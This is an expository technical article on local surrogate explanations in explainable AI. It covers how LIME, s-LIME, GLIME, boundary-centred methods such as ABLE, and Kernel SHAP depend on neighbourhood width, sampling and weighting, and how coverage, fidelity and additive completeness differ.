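# The locality assumption in local surrogate explanations and its effect on completeness

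## What a local explanation claims and what it leaves out

Local surrogate explanations are a family of methods in explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. A bank may use a neural network to score credit applications, and an applicant with a low score may ask why. The network has too many parameters for anyone to read the answer from them, and an outside auditor may have no access to them at all. A local surrogate method therefore treats the network as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. A program feeds the network many altered copies of the application, records the scores, and fits a much simpler model to them, such as a short weighted sum or an if-then rule. The applicant receives this simpler model as the explanation.

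The network in this example is the target model, the model being explained. The explaining program (the explainer) can only query it. The application is the instance, and the weighted sum or rule is the surrogate. The procedure relies on the locality assumption, often unstated, that the explanation need hold only for this instance and inputs like it. This assumption allows the surrogate to be short, but it also means that the explanation leaves out most of what the target model does, usually with no way for the reader to tell how much is missing.

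### The common recipe

Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) condense the procedure into four lines of pseudo-code in *Understanding surrogate explanations*. The explainer samples a neighbourhood of the instance, obtains the target model's outputs on the samples, optionally weights each sample by its closeness to the instance, and fits an interpretable model to the result. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the best known explainer of this type, and a number of others follow this procedure, differing mainly in how they sample and weight.

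An explainer first needs a vocabulary, the set of features or conditions that its explanations can mention. Liu and Zhang (2022) define it in *ReX* as a set of predicates, each comparing one feature of the input with a constant. In LIME, the surrogate is a weighted sum of such predicates, each counting as 1 where it holds and 0 where it does not. In Anchors, a later explainer, the surrogate is a conjunction of predicates that must all be true of the instance.

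A target model that labels film reviews positive or negative might receive the review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb". The vocabulary might be the presence or absence of each of the review's seven distinct words. The explainer draws strings of seven ones and zeros, deletes the words marked zero, and sends the remaining text to the target model. The surrogate, a regression on the digits rather than the text, might then give "superb" a large positive weight and "thin" a negative one. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) describes how LIME handles other data. LIME divides an image into patches of adjoining pixels, called superpixels, and switches them on or off. For tables, it sorts the values in each column into bins by default, such as ages between 15 and 18.

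### Local and global

A global explanation describes the target model on all inputs. As Akhavan Rahnama (2023) points out in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, global importance scores form a single list for the whole dataset. Local explanations can give each instance its own list. Sokol and Flach place a third scope between the two, the cohort, which is a subgroup of the data or a region of the input space.

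The usual reason for settling for less than a global explanation is size. Liu and Zhang give the example of recurrent neural networks, which process sequences. Researchers have built global surrogates for these networks as finite automata, but the automata grow very large on practical problems and take a long time to extract, so this work has mostly been limited to toy networks. Poyiadzi and colleagues describe a more general trade-off between complexity, fidelity and coverage. In their toy example, a decision tree of depth five with seven leaves agrees with the target model on 92% of a grid of inputs. They argue that in a small region, a tree of that size should do at least as well, or a smaller tree should match it. But they concede that a region small enough for a simple model to fit accurately may be too small for the explanation to be of much use.

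The size of the neighborhood is a choice, and it can reverse the explanation. The same researchers trained a neural network on two interlocking crescents of points, picked one instance, and fitted logistic regressions to samples from circles of four different radii around it. The first feature's coefficient was positive in the widest circle and negative in the narrower ones. The neural network and the instance were the same each time, so whether the feature appeared to count for or against the prediction depended only on the radius.

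### Where locality enters

Locality enters an explanation through the vocabulary, the perturbation distribution (of altered inputs on which the explainer queries the target model), the weighting of the samples, and the reader's own guess about where the explanation applies. Users normally see only the part of the vocabulary that the finished explanation mentions.

The vocabulary of features restricts an explanation before the explainer draws any samples. The superpixels of one photograph are patches of that photograph, so a weight on one of them has no meaning for any other picture. Similarly, weights on the words of one review do not apply to a review that shares none of those words. The user can at least see which features were scored, because each score comes with its feature's name, but the explanation does not show what the vocabulary could not express, such as word order.

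The perturbation distribution determines which neighbourhood counts as local. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list it among five mathematical choices behind feature scores that they say users rarely see. Its effects can be large. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, added independent Gaussian noise to five numerical columns of the Adult dataset of US census records. About 73% of the resulting records were physically impossible, mostly because they contained negative capital gains or losses. Where both entries are zero, noise makes each negative half the time, so at least one is negative in three cases out of four. On a different selection of columns, LIME's own sampler produced hardly any impossible records (0.2%), but a detector of unusual records flagged 35.9% of its output, compared with 10.1% of held-out real records. An explanation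 fitted to such samples describes, to a considerable extent, how the target model treats people unlike any in the data.

The sampler can also change an explanation with little effect on the surrogate's fit. Burger kept the target model fixed and shuffled columns of the sampled neighbourhoods to break the links between features. The top-ranked feature changed for 16% to 20% of the 250 instances, though part of this is noise, because redrawing the sample alone changed it for 8%. The surrogates' mean squared error against the target model on real neighbouring records stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066 throughout.

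Weighting is an optional step, but it can matter more than that suggests. Sokol and Flach note that LIME bins tabular data before sampling, which makes the sampled neighbourhood closer to global than local, and then uses distance weights to compensate. Locality in that case depends largely on the weighting function, called the kernel, and its width. The chart that LIME returns shows features and their scores, but not the sampler or the kernel.

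A reader has to decide whether an explanation of one case also applies to other cases. In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) identify this difficulty in LIME, a method they created. Their example is a LIME explanation of why a model predicts that a certain person earns less than $50,000. They observe that the explanation may be faithful locally, but it is not easy to know what the local region is.

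Readers tend to assume that a local explanation covers more than it does. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people without machine-learning training about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. One of the explanations was a set of curves showing how a single applicant's score would change as one feature varied. All nine interviewees assumed that the trends held for other applicants too. In an online study with 316 participants, the same researchers included questions that could not be answered from the explanation. People who had only a chart of local feature importance, with a short note on what it meant, recognised 28.7% of these questions as unanswerable, though they answered 67.6% correctly when the chart did contain the answer. Only a third of the unanswerable questions were about the model's behaviour towards all applicants.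 The rest were about other things, such as what would happen if a feature's value rose, so the 28.7% figure measures over-reading in general, which includes mistaking local explanations for global ones.

An earlier experiment suggests that better surrogates would not fix this. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people explanations taken directly from transparent models, so there was no surrogate that could be wrong. Participants still inferred information that the explanations did not contain, and were overconfident when they did so. The formats they understood best, including feature importance, also misled them most.

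### Coverage, precision, fidelity and the two completenesses

Coverage is the share of inputs, under a stated distribution, to which an explanation applies. Poyiadzi and colleagues instead represent it by the radius of a sphere around the instance being explained, and Ribeiro and colleagues introduced it as how often people think they can predict the model's behaviour. A share of inputs is easier to interpret than a radius, because a sphere of a given size may hold nearly all of the data or almost none.

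Precision is the share of covered inputs on which the explanation implies the target model's actual output. For a rule, Ribeiro and colleagues write it as the expected value of 1[f(x) = f(z)], where x is the instance, z is drawn from the inputs that meet the rule's conditions, and the bracket equals 1 when the model's two outputs match and 0 otherwise. Precision means little without coverage, because a rule that only the instance satisfies is perfectly precise but useless.

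Fidelity is agreement between the surrogate g and the target model f under a stated evaluation distribution μ, the distribution of inputs on which someone scores the explanation. Burger measures disagreement as the mean of (g(z) − f(z))² over inputs z drawn from μ, and stresses that μ need not be the distribution on which the explainer fitted the surrogate. To see why μ has to be stated, consider an experiment in which Burger trained a neural network on the same sort of crescent-shaped data, chose 50 instances on its decision boundary, and fitted a logistic surrogate around each. The mean squared disagreement was 0.054 over the whole sampled neighbourhood, but 0.109 within a distance of 0.3 from the instance being explained. The overall average was lower because only 4.3% of the samples fell that close, while 78% lay beyond 0.7, where the surrogate did well. Instances on a decision boundary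 are probably a hard case, but they are also the ones people are most likely to want explained.

Additive completeness belongs to explanations that consist of feature scores. It requires the scores to add up to the prediction minus a reference value:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

Here φ_i is the score of feature i, d is the number of features, and x′ is a baseline input such as all zeros or the average of the data. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit, satisfy the equation by construction. The equation involves only x and x′, so it does not establish whether the scores apply to any other input.

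Researchers use "completeness" for both coverage and additive completeness. Sokol and Flach define it as the extent to which an explanation generalises beyond the case that produced it, and they propose measuring it as the proportion of instances to which the explanation applies. Liu and Zhang also report coverage as their measure of completeness. Sarpong and Commey use the word for the additive equation, as does Akhavan Rahnama, whose version has no baseline term. Akhavan Rahnama attributes the property to both LIME and SHAP, a family of explainers based on Shapley values, whereas Sokol and Flach describe LIME as "not complete" in their fact sheet. These descriptions of LIME need not contradict each other, because they concern different properties.

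A local surrogate may be incomplete even at the instance it explains. A regression fitted to thousands of samples may not match the model's prediction at that instance, in which case its terms don't add up to it. Burger found that surrogates fitted with LIME's own sampler missed the target model's output at the instance by 0.089 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### A worked example

An example with a single feature shows how far the two properties can diverge. For the target model f(x) = x² and the instance x = 1, the best straight line at that point is the tangent, g(x) = 2x − 1. Its error is x² − (2x − 1) = (x − 1)².

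A straight line returns a number for every input, so where the surrogate applies depends on how much error we allow. If we allow an error of 0.1, the tangent holds for |x − 1| up to √0.1, or 0.316, which is the interval from 0.684 to 1.316. If inputs are spread evenly over [−3, 3], this interval is 0.632 out of 6, a coverage of 10.5%. The same line covers 31.6% of inputs spread evenly over [0, 2], so coverage needs a stated distribution. Outside the interval, the surrogate can be wrong about direction as well as size. At x = −1 it gives −3 where the target model gives 1, and its slope has the wrong sign for every negative input, which is half of [−3, 3].

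The same prediction can also be explained by a feature score, with x = 0 as the baseline. The only feature receives the whole difference, f(1) − f(0) = 1, so additive completeness is perfect. However, the score does not extend the tenth of the range that the tangent covers. A reader who treated the score as a slope and used the line y = x would stay within the tolerance on only 6.8% of inputs, half of them around the baseline instead of the instance.

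The tangent makes the recipe look better than it is, because a real explainer has no derivative and can only query the model. Suppose that it draws inputs evenly between 1 − h and 1 + h and fits a line by least squares. The slope is 2 whatever the value of h, but the line sits h²/3 above the tangent, because h²/3 is the average of (x − 1)² over the window. With h = 0.5, the surrogate is off by 0.083 at the instance and covers 14.3% of the range, more than the tangent does. With h = 1, it is off by 0.333 at the instance, well outside the tolerance, and holds only in two narrow strips on either side, which total 5.8% of the range. A moderately wide window therefore increases coverage but reduces accuracy at the instance, while a wider one reduces both.

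Researchers have pursued two opposite repairs. One is to make the explainer more local, so that the surrogate is right at least about the instance and its close surroundings. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) proposes finding the part of the decision boundary that matters to the prediction and then sampling around it. In the parabola example, greater locality means shrinking h until the line becomes the tangent, which is exact at x = 1 and a good approximation for 10.5% of inputs.

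The other repair is to make explanations apply more widely, by changing the terms they can use, the inputs the explainer samples, or the number of instances one explanation has to cover. In the parabola example, adding the term x² to the vocabulary makes the surrogate equal the target model everywhere, so its coverage is total. Few target models can be described exactly by adding a single term, and wider coverage will usually require a longer explanation or a looser fit, as the trade-off described by Poyiadzi and colleagues suggests.

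## LIME and the width of the neighbourhood

LIME dates from 2016, and most later local surrogates are variations on it. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) found more than 21,000 papers citing it by January 2025. LIME assumes that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still be simple near a single input. A single number, the width σ, sets the size of this neighbourhood.

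### The algorithm

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the same instance in two ways. The target model's input is x, a list of numbers such as pixel values. The explanation uses x′, a list with a 1 for each interpretable component, such as a word or a patch of a picture, that is present in the instance and a 0 for each that is absent.

As in the earlier film-review example, the explainer switches off a random selection of components, which gives a binary list z′ and a matching input z, and obtains the target model's output f(z). After repeating this N times (15,000 in the authors' experiments), it gives each sample a weight:

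π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is cosine distance for text and Euclidean distance for images. An unaltered copy of the instance has weight 1, a sample at distance σ has weight 0.37, and a sample at distance 3σ has weight 0.0001. The width σ therefore sets how quickly a sample's weight falls with distance.

The surrogate g is a weighted sum of the components, g(z′) = w · z′. Its loss is the squared disagreement with the target model, added up over all samples with the weights above:

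L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The explanation ξ(x) is the surrogate that minimises this loss plus a penalty for complexity:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

G is the family of permitted surrogates, here linear ones, and Ω(g) measures how complicated g is. For text and images, Ω is zero if the surrogate uses at most K components and infinite if it uses more, so K limits the length of the explanation. Finding the exact minimum is intractable, so LIME approximates it by choosing K components with Lasso, a form of regression that drives many weights to zero, and then fitting their weights by least squares.

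Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two weaknesses. Switching patches on and off cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", because no patch carries the tone by itself. There may also be no faithful linear surrogate if the target model is highly non-linear even close to the instance. They suggested estimating the surrogate's fit on the samples and showing it to the user.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested faithfulness on models whose workings were known. These were logistic regressions and decision trees trained on book and DVD reviews, each limited to at most ten words per review. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words in every case. This is good evidence that LIME can pick out the right features when few of them matter, but the test did not measure whether the weights are right or how far from the review they continue to hold.

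### Two defaults at opposite extremes

The original article gives no general rule for choosing σ. LIME's software has defaults, but published accounts differ on the default for tabular data. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) gives it as three quarters of the square root of the number of features, which is 2.7 for a table with 13 features. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives the square root of three quarters of the number of features, which is 3.1 for the same table. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) gives a constant 0.75.

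Either of the larger values makes the neighbourhood very wide. LIME's default version for tabular data divides each feature into four bins and sets a component to 1 if the sample falls into the same bin as the instance. Garreau and von Luxburg write the weight of a sample as exp(−k / 2σ²), where k is the number of features in a different bin. A sample that shares no bin with the instance has a weight of exp(−2/3), or 0.51, with their default and 0.41 with the default that Shrestha and colleagues report. The most distant samples therefore count around half as much as the closest ones, however many features there are.

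Garreau and von Luxburg also showed that as the width grows without limit, LIME's coefficient for a feature becomes, up to a constant factor, the target model's average output when that feature lies in the instance's bin, minus its average output overall. Two applicants aged 16 would then receive the same coefficient for age however much they differed in other respects, so the coefficient would describe a global effect even though it is presented as a local one. More reassuringly, they found that for a linear target model, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the true ones, and features that the target model ignores receive a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise.

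For images, the default width of σ = 0.25 is instead too narrow. If distance is counted in patches, as in *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023), switching off a single patch reduces a sample's weight to e⁻¹⁶, about one ten-millionth.

### Whether a narrower neighbourhood fits better

The premise holds for smooth functions, because any smooth curve looks straight at close range. For the parabola f(x) = x² from the earlier worked example, a line fitted to inputs spread evenly between 1 − h and 1 + h accounts for a fraction 1 / (1 + h²/15) of the variation in f. This fraction is 94% when h = 1 and more than 98% when h = 0.5.

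If the target model instead has a step from 0 to 1 in the middle of the window, the best line accounts for 75% of the variation at every width. If the window contains no step, there is no variation to explain. Decision trees and random forests consist entirely of steps, so narrowing the neighbourhood around an instance cannot make them look more linear.

Shrestha and colleagues used five standard datasets to measure how LIME's error changes with the width of the neighbourhood. For each instance they drew 50,000 test samples from a neighbourhood of the stated width and compared the surrogate's output with the target model's probability. The table gives LIME's root mean squared error for three combinations of dataset and target model.

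| Width σ | Wine, naive Bayes | Wine, random forest | Liver, naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.041 | 0.047 |
| 0.3 | 0.044 | 0.118 | 0.449 |
| 0.5 | 0.103 | 0.185 | 0.296 |
| 1.0 | 0.258 | 0.156 | 0.088 |
| 0.75√n (default) | 0.652 | 0.376 | 0.025 |
| 4.0 | 0.848 | 0.545 | 0.023 |

On the Wine data, the error mostly rises with the width. With naive Bayes at the default width, it reaches 0.652, which is worse than that of a surrogate that always predicts 0.5, since that surrogate's error can never exceed 0.5. Some of the error probably comes from extrapolation. If the 13 features have unit spread, a typical test input at σ = 4 lies about 14 units from the instance, well beyond the samples that LIME draws from the range of the data.

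The Liver column contradicts the simple premise. The error there is largest at σ = 0.3 and almost vanishes at the widest settings, probably because the target model's output is nearly flat over most of a large neighbourhood. Flatness also makes the good scores at σ = 0.1 hard to interpret. A smooth model's output hardly changes over a tiny region, so a constant would score well too, and a small error does not show that the coefficients mean anything. A fair test has to compare the surrogate with a constant, as R² does. R² is the share of the target model's variation that the surrogate accounts for. It is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a surrogate no better than the best constant.

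Users also cannot tune the width against a correct answer, because they do not know the true local importance of each feature. *Regional Explanations* (2026) compares LIME's coefficients at two widths for a random forest trained on German credit data and finds that they differ, which leaves a user with no basis for preferring one set over the other.

### What happens as σ tends to zero

Gaudel and colleagues used LIME, with binning turned off, to explain a random forest trained on the Wine data over a wide range of neighbourhood widths (σ). At σ = 0.1, LIME gave every feature a coefficient of zero. Raising σ from 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features. Over the whole range of widths, the surrogates they plotted accounted for at most 60% of the target model's variation.

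LIME produces the empty explanations because it draws its samples without regard to σ and applies σ only afterwards, when it weights them. As σ shrinks, the instance keeps its weight of 1 while the weights of all the other samples fall towards zero. Eventually the regression has, in effect, a single data point, which a constant fits perfectly.

Drawing more samples does not help much, because the components are binary and no sample can lie between the intact picture and the picture with one patch missing. LIME's default version for tabular data has a similar limit. Every input that shares all of the instance's bins becomes the same row of ones, so the surrogate returns the same number for all of them and cannot describe any change within the bins.

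s-LIME ("smoothed LIME") fixes this by letting each component take any value from 0 to 1, instead of only 0 or 1. An image patch set to 0.9, for example, is a blend of 90% original and 10% black. For images and time series, s-LIME draws each component uniformly between 1 − σ and 1. For tables, it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the instance. All samples have equal weight, so a smaller σ brings them closer to the instance instead of discarding most of them. If the target model is differentiable at the instance, the coefficients approach its gradient there as σ tends to zero. In the parabola example, this gradient is the slope of the tangent.

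Gaudel and colleagues then compared the two methods, each at the width that gave it the highest average R². For a deep network classifying light curves of stars, s-LIME reached 0.87 and LIME 0.44. For a small neural network on the Compas data about criminal defendants, s-LIME reached 0.79 and LIME 0.31. For the VGG16 network on handwritten digits, the two were nearly equal, at 0.56 and 0.57 respectively. A method can score a higher R² because its neighbourhood is easier to fit, so checking whether it recovers the important features is also useful. When the target model was a logistic regression on the Compas data, s-LIME recovered all of these features and LIME recovered 52%.

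Like LIME, s-LIME returns an empty explanation for a random forest when σ is small enough, because the forest's output is flat almost everywhere and its gradient there is zero. This includes the forest Gaudel and colleagues used to demonstrate the problem. In such cases they advise a wider neighbourhood or a rule-based surrogate. s-LIME also does not extend to text, since a word cannot be partly present.

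Even where s-LIME works well, the best width varies between instances. For three instances explained on the same deep network, the best values of σ were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02, a 200-fold range. A width that gives an accurate explanation for one instance may therefore give a poor one for another.

### Sampling nearby instead of reweighting

Tan and colleagues found that at small neighbourhood widths, LIME's distance weights are a main cause of instability, although Ribeiro and colleagues had expected the weights to make LIME fairly robust to sampling noise.

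In the version of LIME that Tan and colleagues analyse, each patch of a picture stays with probability one half, so a typical sample from a picture with 20 patches has lost ten. At σ = 0.25, such a sample has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only samples that have lost at most one patch have weights above 10⁻¹³, and these are 21 of the 2²⁰ possible combinations, or two in 100,000. A run of 5,000 random samples would contain none of them nine times out of ten.

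With weights this small, the disagreement term of the loss is close to zero. LIME's standard software also adds a ridge penalty, which grows with the size of the coefficients. This penalty now dominates the loss and pulls every score towards zero. The ranking that remains depends on which few samples fell nearby, so it changes with the random seed.

GLIME, proposed by Tan and colleagues, builds LIME's weights into the sampling distribution. LIME draws z′ with probability P(z′) and weights it by π(z′), whereas GLIME draws it with a probability proportional to π(z′)P(z′) and weights every sample equally. With unlimited samples and a suitably rescaled penalty, both procedures give the same explanation. With a realistic number, GLIME uses its queries on inputs that affect the result. Tan and colleagues prove that a sample size growing as d⁵ · e^(4/σ²) is enough for GLIME, where d is the number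 of components. Their corresponding guarantee for LIME requires d⁹ · 2^(8d) · e^(8/σ²). Both bounds give sufficient sample sizes, so the gap between them does not prove that LIME needs that many. At σ = 0.25 even the smaller expression exceeds 10²⁷, so the experiments are more informative than the bounds.

Those experiments used 100 ImageNet photographs and two image classifiers. The researchers ran each explainer with ten random seeds and compared the lists of 20 top-ranked patches across runs, measuring overlap as the number of shared patches divided by the number that appeared in either list. At the default width, LIME's overlap was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples. Two versions of GLIME gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples. LIME's R² was also close to zero at σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, which means its surrogates were nearly constant.

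The stability figures at the smallest width need some caution. By the published formula, the reweighted sampler switches a patch off with probability 1 / (1 + e^(1/σ²)). At σ = 0.25 this is about one in nine million, so 2,048 samples of a 20-patch picture would almost always all be copies of the intact picture. Identical samples produce identical explanations, whatever the target model does. GLIME-Gauss avoids this problem because it adds Gaussian noise directly to the picture's features, which alters the inputs at every width. It also avoids LIME's dependence on a replacement colour for missing patches.

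GLIME-Gauss also has a width, the σ used for sampling. Tan and colleagues scored explanations over neighbourhoods of different radii and found that fidelity tended to peak at a radius larger than σ. A reader therefore could not tell from σ where an explanation applies.

Later results on tabular data support local sampling, though not uniformly. Shrestha and colleagues tested LEMON, an explainer that keeps a linear surrogate but draws its samples directly from a ball around the instance. Across their datasets and widths, LEMON's error was on average 47% lower than LIME's. Their own method, HF-LIME, samples in the same way but replaces the linear surrogate with one made of line segments that can bend at chosen points. Its error was 32% lower than LEMON's. The difference fits a distinction that Knab and colleagues draw between locality and fidelity, since a surrogate can have well-placed samples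 and still be too simple to fit them. But a bent surrogate also gives the reader more terms to understand. In a 2025 comparison on six other tabular datasets, described below, GLIME's average R² was, however, 0.502, the same as LIME's.

### Finding the decision boundary first

A narrow neighbourhood around an instance may lie entirely on one side of the target model's decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. A surrogate fitted there uses examples of only one predicted class and can miss what would change the decision. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) therefore argued in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* that the surrogate should be centred on the boundary instead of the instance.

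They began with a random forest trained on two interlocking half-moons of points. LIME drew boundaries with similar slopes for three instances in different places, although the forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each one. They attributed this to LIME's sampler for tabular data, which draws points from the distribution of the whole dataset. Features that matter everywhere then mask features that matter only near the instance.

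Their alternative, Local Surrogate, generates points in a growing sphere around the instance until the target model assigns one to another class. It then samples uniformly from a second sphere centred on that point and fits the surrogate to these samples. The samples usually include both classes, and the surrogate captures the direction of the nearest stretch of the decision boundary.

Laugel and colleagues measured the surrogates' AUC in small spheres around each test instance on four real datasets. AUC is the probability that a surrogate ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, and guessing gives 0.5. Local Surrogate scored 0.96 to default LIME's 0.86 on breast cancer data, 0.85 to 0.67 on credit card defaults, 0.79 to 0.64 on news popularity and 0.98 to 0.85 on tennis matches. They also tried LIME with a narrower kernel, tuned for each dataset. This raised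 its score by at most 0.03 and lowered it slightly on the tennis data, so the kernel width alone did not account for the gap.

Unlike s-LIME, their method works on random forests, which have boundaries even though their gradients are zero. But it still needs a width, the radius of the sphere around the boundary point, which the researchers set to 0.3. When the instance is far from any boundary, the surrogate describes the target model around another point, so it explains more about what would reverse the decision than about how the model behaves around the instance.

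*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) develops the same idea using adversarial attacks, which look for the smallest change to an input that alters the target model's prediction. ABLE first adds small random noise to the instance to create a set of neighbours. For each neighbour, one attack moves it just across the boundary, and another moves the result just back again. The two end points form a pair, one on each side of the boundary. With 150 neighbours, ABLE obtains 300 points and fits a logistic regression to them.

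Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE on six tabular datasets and three types of neural network, 18 target models in all. The most accurate version had an average R² of 0.906, against 0.502 for both LIME and GLIME and 0.612 for the best of the four competing methods. One of ABLE's four versions had the highest R² in 16 of the 18 cases. The two exceptions both involved TabNet, a network designed for tabular data. In one of them, on the Adult census data, LIME scored 0.946 and the best version of ABLE scored 0.874.

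Three of the four versions, including the one that scored 0.906, use attacks that need the network's gradients, so an explainer that can only query the target model can't use them. The fourth version uses only queries and averaged 0.831. It still beat all four competitors on 12 of the 18 target models, and five of its six losses were on TabNet models.

The comparison also evaluates the methods on different distributions. Khadka and colleagues scored ABLE on neighbours within a small radius of the instance, and each competitor on samples from its own neighbourhood. They chose a radius of 0.2 for ABLE because it gave the highest fidelity. Widening the radius to 1.0 lowered the average R² only from 0.908 to 0.890, which suggests that ABLE is not very sensitive to the radius. This result does not show how LIME would have scored on ABLE's neighbours.

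The gain in stability was smaller. The researchers changed each instance slightly and measured the overlap between the five top-ranked features before and after. The average overlap ranged from 0.901 to 0.932 across the versions of ABLE, compared with 0.903 for GLIME and 0.878 for LIME.

### How an average hides a poor local fit

Scores from different neighbourhoods are hard to compare, because each is an average over its own evaluation distribution. If that distribution, μ, covers several separate regions A₁, A₂ and so on, Burger writes the overall squared disagreement as

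D_μ(g, f) = Σ μ(A_k) · D_k(g, f)

where μ(A_k) is the share of test inputs in region A_k and D_k is the mean squared disagreement within it. A region that holds few test inputs contributes little, however badly the surrogate does there.

Burger's experiment with 50 instances on a neural network's decision boundary, described earlier, shows the formula at work. Around each instance, Burger drew 3,000 inputs with unit Gaussian noise to fit the surrogate, and 4,500 more to score it. The mean squared disagreement was 0.1094 within a distance of 0.3 from the instance, 0.0838 between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.0437 beyond that. Weighting each figure by its region's share of the test inputs gives

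0.043 × 0.1094 + 0.174 × 0.0838 + 0.783 × 0.0437 ≈ 0.0535

This matches the reported overall figure of 0.0536 up to rounding. The region closest to the instance contributes only 0.0047 of the total, so doubling the surrogate's error there would raise the overall score to about 0.058.

Burger also compared the surrogate with a constant, using a measure called Target-Model Skill:

TMS = 1 − D_μ(g, f) / D_μ(r, f)

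Here r is a reference predictor, in this case the target model's average output over the fitting samples. A skill of 1 means perfect agreement with the target model, 0 means no improvement on the reference, and a negative value means worse agreement than the reference. The average skill was 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.258 near the instance. Someone who saw only the overall figure would conclude that the surrogate captured most of the target model's behaviour, even though it was only modestly better than a constant close to the instance.

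Fitting the surrogates to the network's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no decisions left the error near the instance almost unchanged, at 0.1093. The loss of detail in the yes-or-no labels therefore did not cause the error.

The experiment fits logistic surrogates directly instead of running LIME, so it does not measure LIME's error. It uses no distance kernel, which would have given nearby samples more influence. But LIME's loss is also a weighted sum over samples, so the same arithmetic applies, and each region affects the fit according to its total weight. More features make the problem worse. Unit Gaussian noise puts about 4% of samples within 0.3 of the instance when there are two features, but only about 1.5 in a billion when there are ten.

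Burger's column-shuffling experiment, described earlier, used LIME's fitting procedure on six columns of the Adult data, with a random forest as the target model. Burger compared LIME's own sampler with one that draws real records from the 150 nearest to the instance, and scored both surrogates on 50 nearby records held back from fitting. The mean squared disagreement was 0.0172 with LIME's sampler and 0.0064 with the real records. The top-ranked feature differed between the two surrogates for 90% of the 250 instances. The samplers differ in how they combine features as well as in spread, so the result does not isolate the effect of width, but it is consistent with the case for sampling nearby.

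Narrower noise also produces fewer implausible inputs, up to a point. Burger sampled around points from data with two features that had a correlation of 0.95, adding noise to each feature independently. When the noise was a quarter as wide as the features' spread, 10.6% of the samples fell in regions where data are rare, about the same as for real draws. When the noise was as wide as the full spread, 66.8% did, but only 17.7% did if the noise preserved the correlation.

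Narrowing the noise does not prevent the physically impossible records described earlier, which made up about 73% of Burger's Gaussian samples from the Adult data. Where a true capital gain or loss is zero, noise of any width makes it negative just as often. Preserving the correlations did not help either. Resampling from the 150 nearest real records produced no impossible records, but it requires real records close to the instance, which an outside auditor who can only query the model may not have.

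## Kernel SHAP, whose scores add up but are not local

LIME needs a width, and no general rule exists for choosing it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed Kernel SHAP, which keeps LIME's linear surrogate but has no width to set. Its scores always add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over the whole population. Because of that average, the scores also depend on how the target model behaves far from the instance.

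### Shapley values and the value function

In game theory, a Shapley value is one player's fair share of what a group earns together. In an explanation, the players are the d features and the earnings are the prediction. The calculation needs a value function v(S), which stands for the target model's output when only the features in a set S, called a coalition, are known. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so the explainer fills the gaps with values from a background dataset, often the training data, and averages the outputs:

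v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

x_S holds the instance's own values for the features in S, and X_rest holds random background values for the others. The value v(∅), with no features known, is the target model's average output, and v(N), with the full set N known, is the prediction f(x).

Adding feature i to a coalition changes the value by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). This change depends on which features are already present, so the Shapley value averages it over every order in which the features could arrive:

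φ_i = Σ w(S) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], with w(S) = |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!

The sum runs over all coalitions that do not contain i. In any single order, each feature starts from the value that the previous one reached, so the changes add up to v(N) − v(∅). Averaging over orders preserves this total, which gives additive completeness with the average output as the reference value:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − E[f(X)]

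Lundberg and Lee call this property "local accuracy", although it concerns only the instance itself. They prove that, for a given v, Shapley values are the only additive scores that have this property and two others: a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score does not fall when the target model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition.

The scores still depend on the choice of v. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, describe a model that recommends applicants to a moving company if they are male and ignores whether they can lift. In their data, every good lifter is male. Lundberg and Lee's original definition replaces missing values with ones consistent with the known values. For a male applicant who lifts well, it gives each feature a score of 0.05, because good lifting implies being male. Kernel SHAP in practice draws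 the missing values without regard to the known ones, and gives 0.10 for being male and 0 for lifting. The two methods give the same scores when the features are independent.

### The scores as a weighted regression

With 20 features there are more than a million coalitions, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical. Kernel SHAP instead fits a linear surrogate, g(S) = φ₀ + the sum of φ_i over the features in S, to the values v(S) by weighted least squares. The weight of a coalition is

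π(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|)]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. Lundberg and Lee prove that with these weights the regression coefficients are the Shapley values. The empty and full coalitions make the denominator zero and so have infinite weight, which forces the surrogate to match v exactly at both. These two conditions fix φ₀ at the average output and the total of the scores at f(x) − E[f(X)].

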